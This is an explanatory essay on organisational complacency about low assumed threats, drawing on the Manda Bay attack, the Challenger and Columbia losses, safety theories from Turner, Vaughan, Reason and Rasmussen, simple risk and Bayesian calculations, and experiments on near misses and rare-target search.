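# Organisational complacency from an assumed low threat in security and safety management

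## What complacency means here, and how it differs from accepted risk

An organisation is complacent about security or safety when it leaves a reassuring belief about danger unchecked despite having a reason and a practical way to check it. U.S. forces had used their base at Manda Bay, on the Kenyan coast, for sixteen years without an attack. On 5 January 2020, thirty to forty fighters from the militant group Al Shabaab attacked the base, broke onto its airfield and killed three Americans. According to U.S. Africa Command's *Consolidated Summary of Approved Findings, Recommendations and Action* (2020), the years without an attack had given the leaders responsible for the base a false sense of security.

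A threat assumption is a belief about who or what could cause harm, and how likely that is, on which the level of protection depends. Every organisation holds many of them and could not work otherwise; a primary school, for example, does not plan for artillery fire. Holding a threat assumption is therefore not in itself a fault, even if the assumption turns out to be false. Some organisations also know of a danger and decide, on the record and with reasons, to live with it. This is accepted risk, and it can look exactly like complacency to an outsider.

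### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The terms come from risk analysis. The *DHS Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010), the glossary of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, defines a threat as anything, natural or man-made, with the potential to do harm. For a deliberate attack, analysts usually express the threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, which depends on what the adversary wants and can do. Vulnerability is whatever leaves a place or system open to attack, commonly measured as the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence is the effect, in lives, money, lost capability or fear. Risk is a function of the three. Information security uses the same parts, as shown by the definitions in the glossary of NIST, the U.S. standards institute.

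The simplest such function is a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose that a successful raid on a depot would cost $100 million, and that a fence and trained guards would cut the raiders' chance of success from 60% to 10%. The yearly benefit of those measures is $50 million multiplied by the yearly likelihood of a raid. A manager who puts that likelihood at one in ten would expect a benefit of $5 million a year. A manager who puts it at one in a thousand would expect only $50,000, and would sensibly do without the fence and guards if they cost $1 million a year. At that cost, the measures break even at a likelihood of 2%. DHS calls this a break-even analysis. The analyst works out how likely an attack must be for a measure to pay for itself, and the people in charge decide whether they believe the true likelihood is higher.

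The threat estimate multiplies everything else, so a low one makes the fence, the guards' training, the night exercises and the evacuation plan all look less valuable by the same factor. In a worked example in the lexicon, an attacker must get past personnel who fail 10% of the time and then equipment that fails 30% of the time, so the attack has a 3% chance of success. But several layers of defence are less reassuring when their budgets depend on the same threat estimate, as they usually do. If an organisation expects no attack, and its personnel consequently fail half the time and its equipment 80% of the time, the attacker's chance rises to 40%.

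Something like this happened at Manda Bay, where the base had prepared its guards for the threat that its leaders expected. The investigating officer called the security force's training "grossly deficient". General Stephen Townsend, who headed U.S. Africa Command, declined to go that far. In the findings that the command approved, the force's organisation, training and defensive plans were "more or less in line with the flawed common understanding" of the enemy.

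A low estimate also reduces the effort that goes into checking whether it is right, because organisations have to justify spending on intelligence analysts, patrols and inspections by the same calculation.

### Three forms of the belief

The simplest form of the belief is that nobody wants to attack a site, and the evidence is usually that nobody has. In other cases, people accept that a danger exists but assume that a host or partner, such as a landlord, an allied army or a contractor, is dealing with it. In others, a buyer believes a seller's claims and relies on a detector, lock or building material that does not work as advertised.

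The belief in a partner or a seller often rests on an assurance, a statement by another party that something is safe or protected. An assurance needs verification, meaning a check by someone who does not depend on the party that gave it. A certificate from a laboratory that the seller chose and paid is weak verification, if it is verification at all. Sometimes people have no assurance and only guess who is responsible. The forms also overlap, as they did at Manda Bay. The site had a benign reputation, and U.S. Africa Command found that force-protection experts at its air component had also wrongly believed that the host nation was responsible for protecting the airfield.

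A buyer who trusts a worthless lock has misjudged vulnerability but may have judged the threat correctly. The practical result is much the same, because the buyer thinks harm is unlikely and spends less on the protection behind the lock. "Threat assumption" therefore covers this case as well.

### A test with four conditions

The following test is this text's own; it does not come from a standard or an official inquiry. An organisation was complacent if all four of these held:

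1. Its level of protection depended on the threat assumption.
2. There was evidence against the assumption, or some other reason to check it, at the time.
3. A feasible check existed and nobody made it.
4. Nobody with authority had accepted the risk on the record and with reasons.

The first condition excludes organisations that saw the danger clearly but lacked the money or the permission to act, because their inaction did not come from a belief that the threat was low.

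The second condition includes the words "at the time" because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once its outcome is known. These words make the condition harder to satisfy than it looks. Baldor (2022), in *Pentagon spokesman John Kirby holds briefing on failures*, quotes Townsend as saying that warnings of an imminent Al Shabaab attack arrived every day and most came to nothing. One vague report among hundreds is weak evidence, even if it later proves correct. A change in the site itself is a much better reason to review the old estimate, because its basis no longer holds. Manda Bay became a full-time airfield in 2016, but its protection did not change.

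Feasibility in the third condition depends on the means the organisation had at the time. A phone call to the host is nearly always feasible, but a full-scale trial of a product may not be.

The fourth condition is stricter than official usage. The DHS lexicon defines risk acceptance as an "explicit or implicit decision" not to act on a risk. That definition may be adequate for describing strategies, but if implicit decisions count, leaving a gate unlocked always amounts to accepting the risk, and no organisation could ever be complacent. The reasons for a decision matter as well as the record of it, because they can go out of date. The same lexicon defines acceptable risk as a level at which no action seems warranted "at a given point in time". It also gives an example of a decision, based on a calculation, to leave a place less protected than it could be. A proposed security policy would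 have to cut the probability of attack a hundredfold before its benefits equalled its costs. The analysts judge this unlikely, so the policy fails the cost-benefit test.

Three invented cases show how the test works.

A chemicals distributor keeps no night guard at a rural depot because it has had no break-in for twelve years. In spring the police write that thieves have emptied two similar depots nearby. The distributor's insurer offers a free security survey, but the manager never books it, and head office has never discussed the matter. Thieves arrive in autumn. All four conditions for complacency already held in summer, so the distributor would have been complacent even if the thieves had never come.

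Suppose a water company has forty unstaffed pumping stations. Its engineers report that an intruder could easily get into any of them but would at worst interrupt the supply to a few streets for an afternoon. Fencing them all would use up the money set aside for replacing a failing main, so the board decides not to. It records the decision and the reason in its minutes and sets a date for review. Even if vandals wreck a pump a year later, this is accepted risk rather than complacency. The board may still have chosen badly, and critics can use the minutes to argue that it did.

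In a doubtful case, a small clinic relies on the maker's certificate when it buys electronic door locks. A nurse mentions that one door opened without a badge, and a technician finds a bent latch and repairs it. Months later, an intruder gets in through a flaw in the locks' software. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the nurse's remark was a reason to check the whole system or only the door, and whether a clinic of that size could have found someone to test the software. An assessor should then report that the test does not settle the case.

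### The objection that complacency explains nothing

Some safety researchers distrust the word "complacency" altogether. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use as their main example "automation-induced complacency", the supposed tendency of pilots and other operators to stop watching a machine that usually works. They treat it as a folk model, roughly an explanation with more common-sense appeal than scientific support. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into smaller, measurable parts, that these models cannot be falsified, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never built to describe.

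SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, makes the first charge, that an investigator who writes "complacency" in place of "human error" still has not explained anything. The charge that the diagnosis cannot be falsified follows from this. If the only sign that guards were complacent is that they missed an intruder, no fact could count against complacency as the explanation. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a page by an aviation consultancy, illustrates how the word is stretched. It gathers official and industry uses, including a police helicopter flight that continued at night in worsening conditions, business pilots who skipped checks of their flight controls, a miscalculation of take-off performance at a pilot's home airport, and a service inquiry into a soldier's death while parachuting for sport. These cases have little in common, and Aerossurance notes that some documents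 use the term without defining it.

Researchers who want to keep the concept have tried to define it by observable features. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that there is still no consensus on an exact definition, but that a working one can be built from features common to accident analyses and laboratory studies. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring the tendency, lists these features: a human operator monitors an automated system, the operator monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performance failures follow.

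The four conditions apply the same approach to organisations, and they answer much of the objection. A budget, a file or a witness can establish or refute each one. A board minute can overturn a finding of complacency, and so can proof that no check was possible. None of the conditions depends on what anyone felt, which fits Dekker and Hollnagel's own proposal to shift from uncertain states of mind to characteristics of performance. Unlike the working definition for operators, the test does not require a resulting failure. The word can therefore also apply to those who were lucky enough to avoid a disaster, and a disaster cannot be used as proof that complacency caused it.

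But "reason to check" and "feasible" remain matters of judgement, as the clinic showed. The norm for how often an operator should look at a display also depends on judgement, since somebody has to set it. A more serious weakness is that the test classifies cases without explaining them. U.S. Africa Command wrote of a "general culture of complacency" at every echelon, but that phrase does not explain why one commander after another accepted the defences he found. Facts in the same document, such as the change of mission and the confusion over who guarded the airfield, are more informative. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, have since criticised the wider habit of viewing people as components of work systems. An account that stops at the slack commander invites that view, because it implies that replacing him would solve the problem.

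### Safety and security

The literature on automation comes largely from aviation safety. Safety, in this sense, deals with harm that no adversary causes, so nobody is waiting to exploit a crew's lapse in attention. DHS uses the term "accidental hazard" for a source of harm that arises from negligence, error or unintended failure. Security deals with people who intend harm and look for unguarded places. DHS calls this an "adaptive risk" because such people can change what they do in response to defences.

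The product above treats threat and vulnerability as independent. That is about right for a corroding pipe, because leaving a weld uninspected does not make it corrode faster. But when an adversary can choose between targets, the likelihood of an attack depends partly on how easy it would be, so weak protection raises the threat as well as the vulnerability. DHS makes a related point about estimating the risk that would exist without any controls. Imagining the countermeasures gone gives a reasonable approximation for natural hazards but a poor one for crime and terrorism, because it leaves out how intelligent adversaries would respond to the lack of countermeasures.

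Protecting one place does not remove the threat to its neighbours either. The lexicon describes threat shifting, in which adversaries who meet an obstacle change their timing, target, resources or method. Barriers around one government building may send attackers to the one next door. Defenders still gain something when the change delays the attacker or exposes him to surveillance, but he may also end up with a more damaging plan.

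A record without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of a low threat in security than in safety. Years without an accident help show how often accidents happen, provided the work has stayed the same, whereas years without an attack may only mean that no capable enemy has yet taken an interest. One eventually did at Manda Bay, where, as Townsend put it in U.S. Africa Command's findings, the enemy "observed, discerned and attacked our insufficient security posture".

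## How a quiet record turns into a belief in safety: the theory

Catastrophes are so rare that most organisations handling dangerous materials never have one of their own to learn from. *Self evaluation tool*, a checklist from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), warns that a "sense of false security" can then easily dull their diligence. This is true, but years without a catastrophe can still contain signs of danger. Before the disasters that researchers have studied most closely, people saw damage or heard complaints, often wrote them down, and still concluded that all was well. Since the 1970s, sociologists, psychologists and engineers have tried to explain how this happens. They worked mostly on accidents, and some of their findings do not hold when someone is deliberately looking for a weakness.

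### Warnings that do not fit the belief

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, started from the reports of public inquiries into three major disasters. In a 1976 article and the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), both of which the retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes at length, he divided the course of a disaster into six stages. In the first, people share certain beliefs about the hazards around them and take precautions to match. In the second, the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs pile up while people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the defences, and the onset of the disaster follows at once. Rescue and salvage come next. In the last stage, which Turner called cultural readjustment, an inquiry makes recommendations and people revise their beliefs and rules.

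Turner sorted the reasons why people miss the warnings, and called the result a failure of foresight. Rigid beliefs lead people to dismiss complaints from outsiders or to focus on a lesser problem (a "decoy") that hides a greater one. When people handle information, a message can get lost among irrelevant information. People sometimes break precautionary rules, and nobody objects because the rules are out of date or unknown to them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger even as it emerges.

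His definition of incubation covers only events that people failed to notice or misunderstood. If they recognised a warning but responded badly, he would more likely call the result an accident than a disaster. A danger that a board has understood, recorded and accepted is therefore not incubating in his sense.

Turner also suggested that whole organisations miss the same thing because they achieve a minimum of coordination by getting their decision-makers to "all neglect the same kinds of consideration". An assumption that the threat is low works this way. Once everyone has agreed that nobody will raid the depot, the architect, the personnel manager and the accountant can each work without thinking about raiders. This saves a great deal of effort, but it also leaves nobody whose job is to question the assumption. Turner added that powerful groups can determine which hazards the organisation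 recognises at all.

The theory predicts that an investigator who looks back from a disaster will find warnings, usually years of them, and this prediction is also its weak point. A contributor to ccrm90, a Substack newsletter, asks how far back to look for the start of an incubation period, and finds any answer somewhat arbitrary. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, made a more damaging criticism, which *Barry Turner* also quotes. He wrote that accident investigations are "left censored" because they examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Suppose that nine in ten plants that had a disaster had ignored warnings, and that eight in ten plants that never had one had ignored just as many. An ignored warning would then hardly help anyone tell which plants were in danger.

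### How an exception becomes the rule

Diane Vaughan, another American sociologist, was looking for a case of organisational misconduct when the space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (about 12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, the U.S. space agency. It was 36°F (about 2°C) at liftoff. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died.

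Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Cultures*, reconstructs how people at NASA came to think they understood the problem. In the archives, she found that they had followed the agency's decision procedure consistently from flight to flight. They were not the "amoral, calculating managers" she had expected from the official report.

The design specifications did not permit any erosion of the O-rings, but hot gas eroded one on the shuttle's second flight. Engineers analysed the damage and calculated a safety margin, which showed that the design could tolerate even more erosion. Managers accepted the result, and later decisions relied on that precedent.

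The pattern of the damage then made the precedent harder to overturn. Flights with erosion were sometimes followed by flights with little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the fault. Some damage was outside anything they had seen, but the circumstances were so unusual that they did not expect it to happen again. When erosion eventually became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. NASA lowered the problem's rank in its official system for classifying risks. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

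NASA halted flights to repair faults that clearly threatened to destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But it would not delay flights and spend money on a thorough hazard analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. People who had completed every required step were further reassured, because they were convinced that they had done all they could.

What people knew about the seals also depended on their position in the organisation. Vaughan (2015) calls this structural secrecy and devotes a chapter to it in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), who apply her theory to AI developers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, define it as the way the division of labour and reporting through a hierarchy impede the flow of information that matters for safety. This can happen without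 anyone hiding anything. At a guarded warehouse, for instance, the night guard may know that a camera is broken, the contractor may know that the repair will take three months, and the manager may know only that the site has cameras.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Designers had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged tiles on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, NASA classed it as a maintenance problem. Engineers had written a series of worried memos about the O-rings, but Vaughan found no similar series about the foam. An investigator who relies on written warnings as proof that people had reason for doubt could therefore miss the cases in which the belief in safety was strongest. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003),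 a chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, discusses both losses under a heading that joins her term to Turner's "failures of foresight".

Vaughan denies that individual complacency explains either accident. On a strict reading, NASA does not meet the four-part test for organisational complacency either. Its protection depended on a belief about the O-rings, and the erosion was a reason to check that belief. NASA examined the damage after every flight and accepted the risk on paper, with reasons, so the fourth condition fails. However, engineers took less damage to mean that the repair had worked, assumed that strange damage would not recur, and treated frequent damage as normal. Hardly any pattern short of a lost shuttle could have counted against flying. If no result of a review could count against a decision, the decision has the paperwork of an accepted risk but little of its substance. Anyone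 assessing such a case should ask what result would have changed the reviewers' minds.

### Defences that fail without a sign

Turner and Vaughan describe people interpreting warnings. Often there is nothing to interpret, because a defence can stop working without any visible result.

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, distinguishes active failures from latent ones in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). An active failure is a mistake or violation with an immediate bad effect, typically made by a pilot, a train driver or a control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action that does no harm, perhaps for years, until it combines with a local trigger. Designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff are the most likely to cause latent failures. Reason compared these failures to "resident pathogens"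 in a body and later called them latent conditions.

His figures come from an analysis of 180 reports of significant events in the nuclear industry in 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. At least 92% of these were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8%. The 8% figure depends on how one assigns blame. It matches the share that the analysis attributed to failure to follow procedures, while poor training and deficient documents were counted as the organisation's failings. Even so, a manager who watches only the operators will miss most of what can go wrong.

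Reason's account of feedback is the most directly relevant to the quiet record. When a factory raises its output, managers get quick, clear and welcome news of it. Information about safety, he writes, is "largely negative, intermittent, often deceptive", and may become compelling only after a major accident or a string of incidents. Spending on production also has a more certain return than spending on safety, at least in the short term, so managers tend to settle conflicts between the two in favour of production. The same holds for security, where a guard who sleeps through every patrol will, in most years, hand in the same reports as one who walks them all.

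The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures working life as a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the firm, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes work unsafe. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen likens to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Management pushes them away from bankruptcy, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork. Both pressures push them towards the boundary of safe operation. Unlike the other two, this boundary is hard to see, because in a system with several layers of protection a breach of one layer "has no immediate, visible effect".

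His example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized. People working on the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crewing had each tried to save money or time in their own department. Whether any one saving was safe depended on the others, and none of these people could see them all.

Rasmussen and Reason explain major accidents differently. Reason wrote of an "adverse conjunction" of causes, each necessary and none sufficient. In his famous Swiss cheese model, the defences are slices, and harm gets through when the holes happen to line up. Rasmussen attributed the major accidents he cited to a systematic drift under pressure to cut costs, which wears down all the defences together, rather than to a coincidence of independent failures. On his account, if one trigger had not released the accident, another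 probably would have. Turner had already taken much the same view, calling it most unlikely that random events alone could produce a large-scale disaster. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, shows that Rasmussen's assumptions produce the drift he described, although it cannot show that real firms behave as he assumed.

Applying Reason's model to security means dropping its element of chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random and that the model stresses "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". A burglar, however, can watch a site until the holes line up, or make a new one. Latent failures are just as real in security, but multiplying their separate probabilities will make the site look safer than it is.

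Later writers often list these theories side by side. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), for example, applies them to recent incidents with AI agents. But an investigator would look for different evidence under each theory. If Turner is right, the files should contain scattered warnings that nobody put together. If Vaughan is right, they should contain a series of minutes explaining why each warning was acceptable. An investigator following Reason would search for old decisions by people far from the scene, while one following Rasmussen might find no warnings, only a long series of sensible economies.

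Reason and Rasmussen therefore proposed different remedies. Reason wanted organisations to gather information on the early, general causes of failure, such as poor training, instead of waiting for accident reports. Rasmussen doubted the value of just widening the safety margin, because people adapt and use it up. In his view, safety campaigns help only while they keep countering the pressure to economise. He saw more promise in making the boundary of safe operation visible, so that people know when they are close to it. Both remedies require someone to recognise a weakness before it causes harm. Reason conceded that his metaphor would fail if latent failures could be identified only after an accident.

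### Whether an organisation can stay worried

Some organisations seem to avoid becoming complacent. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied American air traffic control, an electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, all of which did hazardous work under time pressure with very few serious failures. According to Reason, who summarises the research, authority in these organisations normally followed a routine hierarchy, but when the load rose it passed to whoever had the relevant skill. If one controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered behind the chair, pointed silently at dangers and left when the load eased.

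Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, named one habit of high-reliability organisations "preoccupation with failure". Reason (2000) likewise describes these organisations as "constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure". His chapter *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* explains that their members treat a small error as a likely sign of wider trouble and look for reforms to the whole system instead of a local repair. They do not take the past as "an infallible guide to the future". When NASA found the first eroded O-ring, it asked how much erosion the joint could stand, whereas an organisation with this habit would have asked what else was wrong with the joint.

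La Porte himself warned, as *NASA Cultures* summarises his argument, that such organisations must not become too obsessed with safety, because a shuttle that never flies is also a failure. The evidence is also incomplete, because researchers chose these organisations for their good records. Perrow found a corresponding gap in accident inquiries. To learn whether worry produces reliability, researchers would also have to find organisations that worried just as much and had accidents anyway.

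Perrow thought that some accidents would happen however much people worried about them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), from which *Barry Turner* quotes extensively, he argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling are dangerous in combination. In an interactively complex system, small faults affect one another in ways that nobody expected and operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. If a system has both properties, two or more minor failures will sooner or later combine into what Perrow called a system accident, which conventional safety devices cannot rule out. Reason gives some support to this argument when he notes that elaborate layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who run it.

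Perrow's claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. He wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a preventable major failure, and that only "a substantial minority" were system accidents. Later he attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisational and ultimately sociocultural causes. The second edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, objects that complexity and coupling are hard to use in analysis and probably not independent of each other. Vaughan takes a middle position. She accepts that nobody can prevent every accident, but considers the two shuttle losses preventable because their incubation periods were so long.

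A true system accident would not count as complacency, since no feasible check would have revealed it. Perrow's theory is little excuse for much simpler failures, such as an unguarded gate or a letter from the landlord that nobody followed up.

### How much a quiet record proves

Barkett and colleagues describe the step from "no disaster so far" to "safe" as "logically invalid". It is invalid as a deduction, but a quiet record is still evidence of safety, and the strength of that evidence can be worked out with a short calculation. None of the theorists above does this.

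Let p be the chance of an attack in any one year. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the probability of n years without an attack is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long quiet record unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound, which comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05:

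upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Quiet years | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2% |

Manda Bay had gone sixteen years without an attack, the last four as a full-time airfield. That record alone cannot rule out a yearly chance of attack as high as 17%, or roughly one attack every six years. If the site changed so much that only the last four years count, the bound rises to 53%. The depot in the earlier break-even example needed protection if the yearly likelihood of a raid exceeded 2%. It would need 149 years without a raid to rule out a likelihood above 2% from its own history.

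The 17% figure is an upper bound, not the estimated chance of an attack next year, and it does not mean that managers should plan for the worst figure in the table. They may have other good grounds for a low estimate, such as intelligence about the groups in the area, but the quiet years alone do not justify one. A clean record is better evidence where the same operation happens very often. An air traffic control centre that handles a thousand flights a day gathers more trials in a week than a guard post would in many centuries if each year counted as one trial.

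Pooling records from several depots helps only if the depots are alike and incidents at one are independent of incidents at the others. Thirty such depots with five quiet years each add up to 150 site-years, which is just enough for the 2% bound.

An adversary who adapts breaks both assumptions. The chance of an attack changes with the defences at the site and at other targets. The years are also not independent, because a group that has decided to leave a site alone may keep to that decision for a long time and then reverse it. If the group reviews its targets every four years, sixteen quiet years contain only four decisions, and the same formula, with n equal to 4, allows a 53% chance that the next review selects the site as a target. The formula also does not account for a group that is already preparing an attack, because a site that is being watched can have the same quiet record as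 one that is being ignored.

This also assumes that staff would notice an attack, which is reasonable for an armed raid but much less so for a thief who copies files or tests a door and leaves. If staff detect only one intrusion in four, sixteen years without a detected intrusion are compatible with a yearly chance of intrusion of about 68%. If they detect fewer than about one in six, the record does not rule out any yearly chance, even 100%.

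### What an assurance is worth

People without a record of their own often rely on what someone else tells them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much they should change their belief in response. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 sites are insecure. Before hearing anything, a tenant should put the chance that a given site is insecure at 20%. The landlord calls 99% of secure sites secure, but also 90% of insecure ones, so he gives his assurance for 792 of the 800 secure sites and 180 of the 200 insecure ones. Of the 972 sites he calls secure, 180 are insecure, so his assurance lowers the chance that a site is insecure from 20% to about 18.5%.

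Suppose an independent inspector replaces the landlord and also passes 99% of secure sites, but only 10% of insecure ones. The inspector then passes 792 secure sites and 20 insecure ones, so a site that passes has about a 2.5% chance of being insecure.

The landlord and the inspector are equally accurate about secure sites. All the difference lies in how often each would say "secure" of a site that is not. In symbols, where I stands for "insecure" and S for the statement "secure":

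P(I | S) = P(S | I) × P(I) / [P(S | I) × P(I) + P(S | not I) × P(not I)]

The left side is the chance that the site is insecure given the assurance. The value of an assurance therefore depends on what the landlord would have said if the locks were broken. If he would have said much the same, because he never looked or because he wants the rent, the tenant learns almost nothing from it. The tenant learns a great deal when the landlord withholds his assurance, since he does so for only 28 sites and 20 of those are insecure.

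Bayes' rule also applies when an alarm stays silent. If there is a 20% chance that an intruder has entered a computer network, and the alarm catches 90% of intruders and never gives a false alarm, its silence lowers that chance to about 2.4%. If the alarm catches only 10% of intruders, its silence lowers the chance only to about 18.4%, and so is weak evidence that the network is safe.

Repetition helps only if the sources are independent. About 24 landlords of this kind, each judging separately, would match one inspection. Two independent inspections would reduce the chance of an insecure site to about 0.25%, but if the second inspector copied the first one's report, the chance would stay at 2.5% even though the file held two certificates. Large organisations often produce such copies. A director may hear from five departments that the landlord guards the building when all five took it from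 the same old lease. She then has only one assurance, which is no more reliable than whatever check the landlord made.

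## What experiments show about rare threats, near misses and trusted systems

A quiet year or a silent alarm can justify some reassurance, and experiments can show whether people take too much. Perrow objected that accident inquiries examine only the systems that failed. Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter can give a piece of information to half the participants, withhold it from the rest and compare the two groups. However, participants usually work alone for about an hour and lose little if they are wrong.

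### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late defence. Most of the experiments concern luck alone. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) excludes last-minute interventions and covers only good outcomes that depended on chance. A late defence that works is some evidence that the defences are sound, so excluding such cases makes it easier to interpret how people respond to outcomes that give no such evidence, such as a storm happening to turn away.

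Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, suspected that managers count near misses as successes, even though only luck prevented failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss much like the successful one, and clearly higher than the one whose mission had failed.

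In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. The groups differed little in one of these experiments, whose materials Dillon and Tinsley published separately. Both received data on failures, and one also read a paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information chose the riskier course more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

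That last finding matters because lowering the estimate can sometimes be reasonable. Suppose an oil company thinks it equally likely that a severe storm wrecks one rig in ten or one rig in two, an average of 30%. If its rig survives one such storm, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 64%, and the average falls to about 24%. If the company already knew the true figure, one survival should not change its estimate. People who take more risk while their stated odds stay the same have not learned anything about the hazard.

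A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Suppose thieves cut through a depot's fence at night and run off when a lorry happens to pass. The manager can report that they took nothing, which suggests resilience, meaning that the site can withstand an attack, or that they were two minutes from the stock, which suggests vulnerability. Dillon reports in *Close encounters* that people who see a near miss as a sign of resilience are less likely to protect themselves against the next hazard, and that information about the harm that almost occurred counteracts this. Tinsley and her colleagues found the pattern in decisions about a cruise, an oil rig in the path of a storm, and a household facing a hurricane.

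Later experiments added a comparison group that was told nothing about past events. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), participants considered a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to take protective measures than both those who had read nothing and those who had read about a near miss with conspicuous bad effects. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, and this optimism statistically accounted for the difference in their decisions. Their appetite for risk was the same in every group. Expertise does not seem to prevent the effect. *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a Newswise press release about a study by the same researchers, reports it among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

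The effect is better established than its explanation. The 2008 paper attributed it to people feeling less at risk, the 2015 paper to optimism, and Dillon elsewhere to a weaker sense of how bad the consequences would be. These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. All these experiments come from one small group of researchers, so replications by others would be valuable.

Evidence from real hurricanes is weaker. Dillon describes a 1998 study in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect in South Carolina, where some residents had evacuated before Hurricane Bertha missed the state in 1996. When Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that year, the earlier evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions. This is not quite a failed replication, because a false alarm for someone who fled differs from a lucky escape for someone who stayed.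 But it shows that an effect found with written scenarios may be small compared with everything else people consider when a storm is coming.

Written scenarios are less artificial for organisations than for households. A director who sets a security budget seldom witnesses an incident and instead reads about it in a report, much as the participants did. Whoever writes the report therefore has some influence over whether the board sees the incident as a sign of resilience or vulnerability. The participants' ratings of the project manager are also relevant, since organisations do promote people on results. If they reward lucky managers like successful ones, those managers will repeat the same decisions with more authority, which is one way the normalisation of deviance could begin.

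Unlike an organisation, a participant in an experiment cannot order an investigation. The experiments also do not show what happens when several people with different experiences decide together. Dillon calls this a logical next step for research, and asks which interpretation would prevail if some members of a group had seen a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. In an organisation, the answer may depend on who holds the budget. A near miss also meets the second condition for complacency, a reason to check at the time, but the experiments suggest that people can take it as a reason to relax.

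### Rare targets

Checkpoint screeners come to expect harmless bags because they have looked at thousands of them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) simulated the job by asking people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered displays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

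Another test mixed targets of different frequencies. People missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the rarest. They still missed many rare targets even though the common ones gave them frequent practice at answering "yes", so the problem was not only a habit of answering "nothing there". A guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, makes the same point. A screener who regularly confiscates water bottles probably gets no better at spotting a bomb.

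People searching for very rare items can miss them far more often than less rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a smartphone game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The underlying study, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, drew on millions of trials, but some of the gap could be because some rare items were also harder to recognise.

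The usual explanation is a shift in the decision threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks, assumes that every look at a bag gives some evidence for or against a target. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, a screener should answer "target" when

P(evidence | target) / P(evidence | no target) > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

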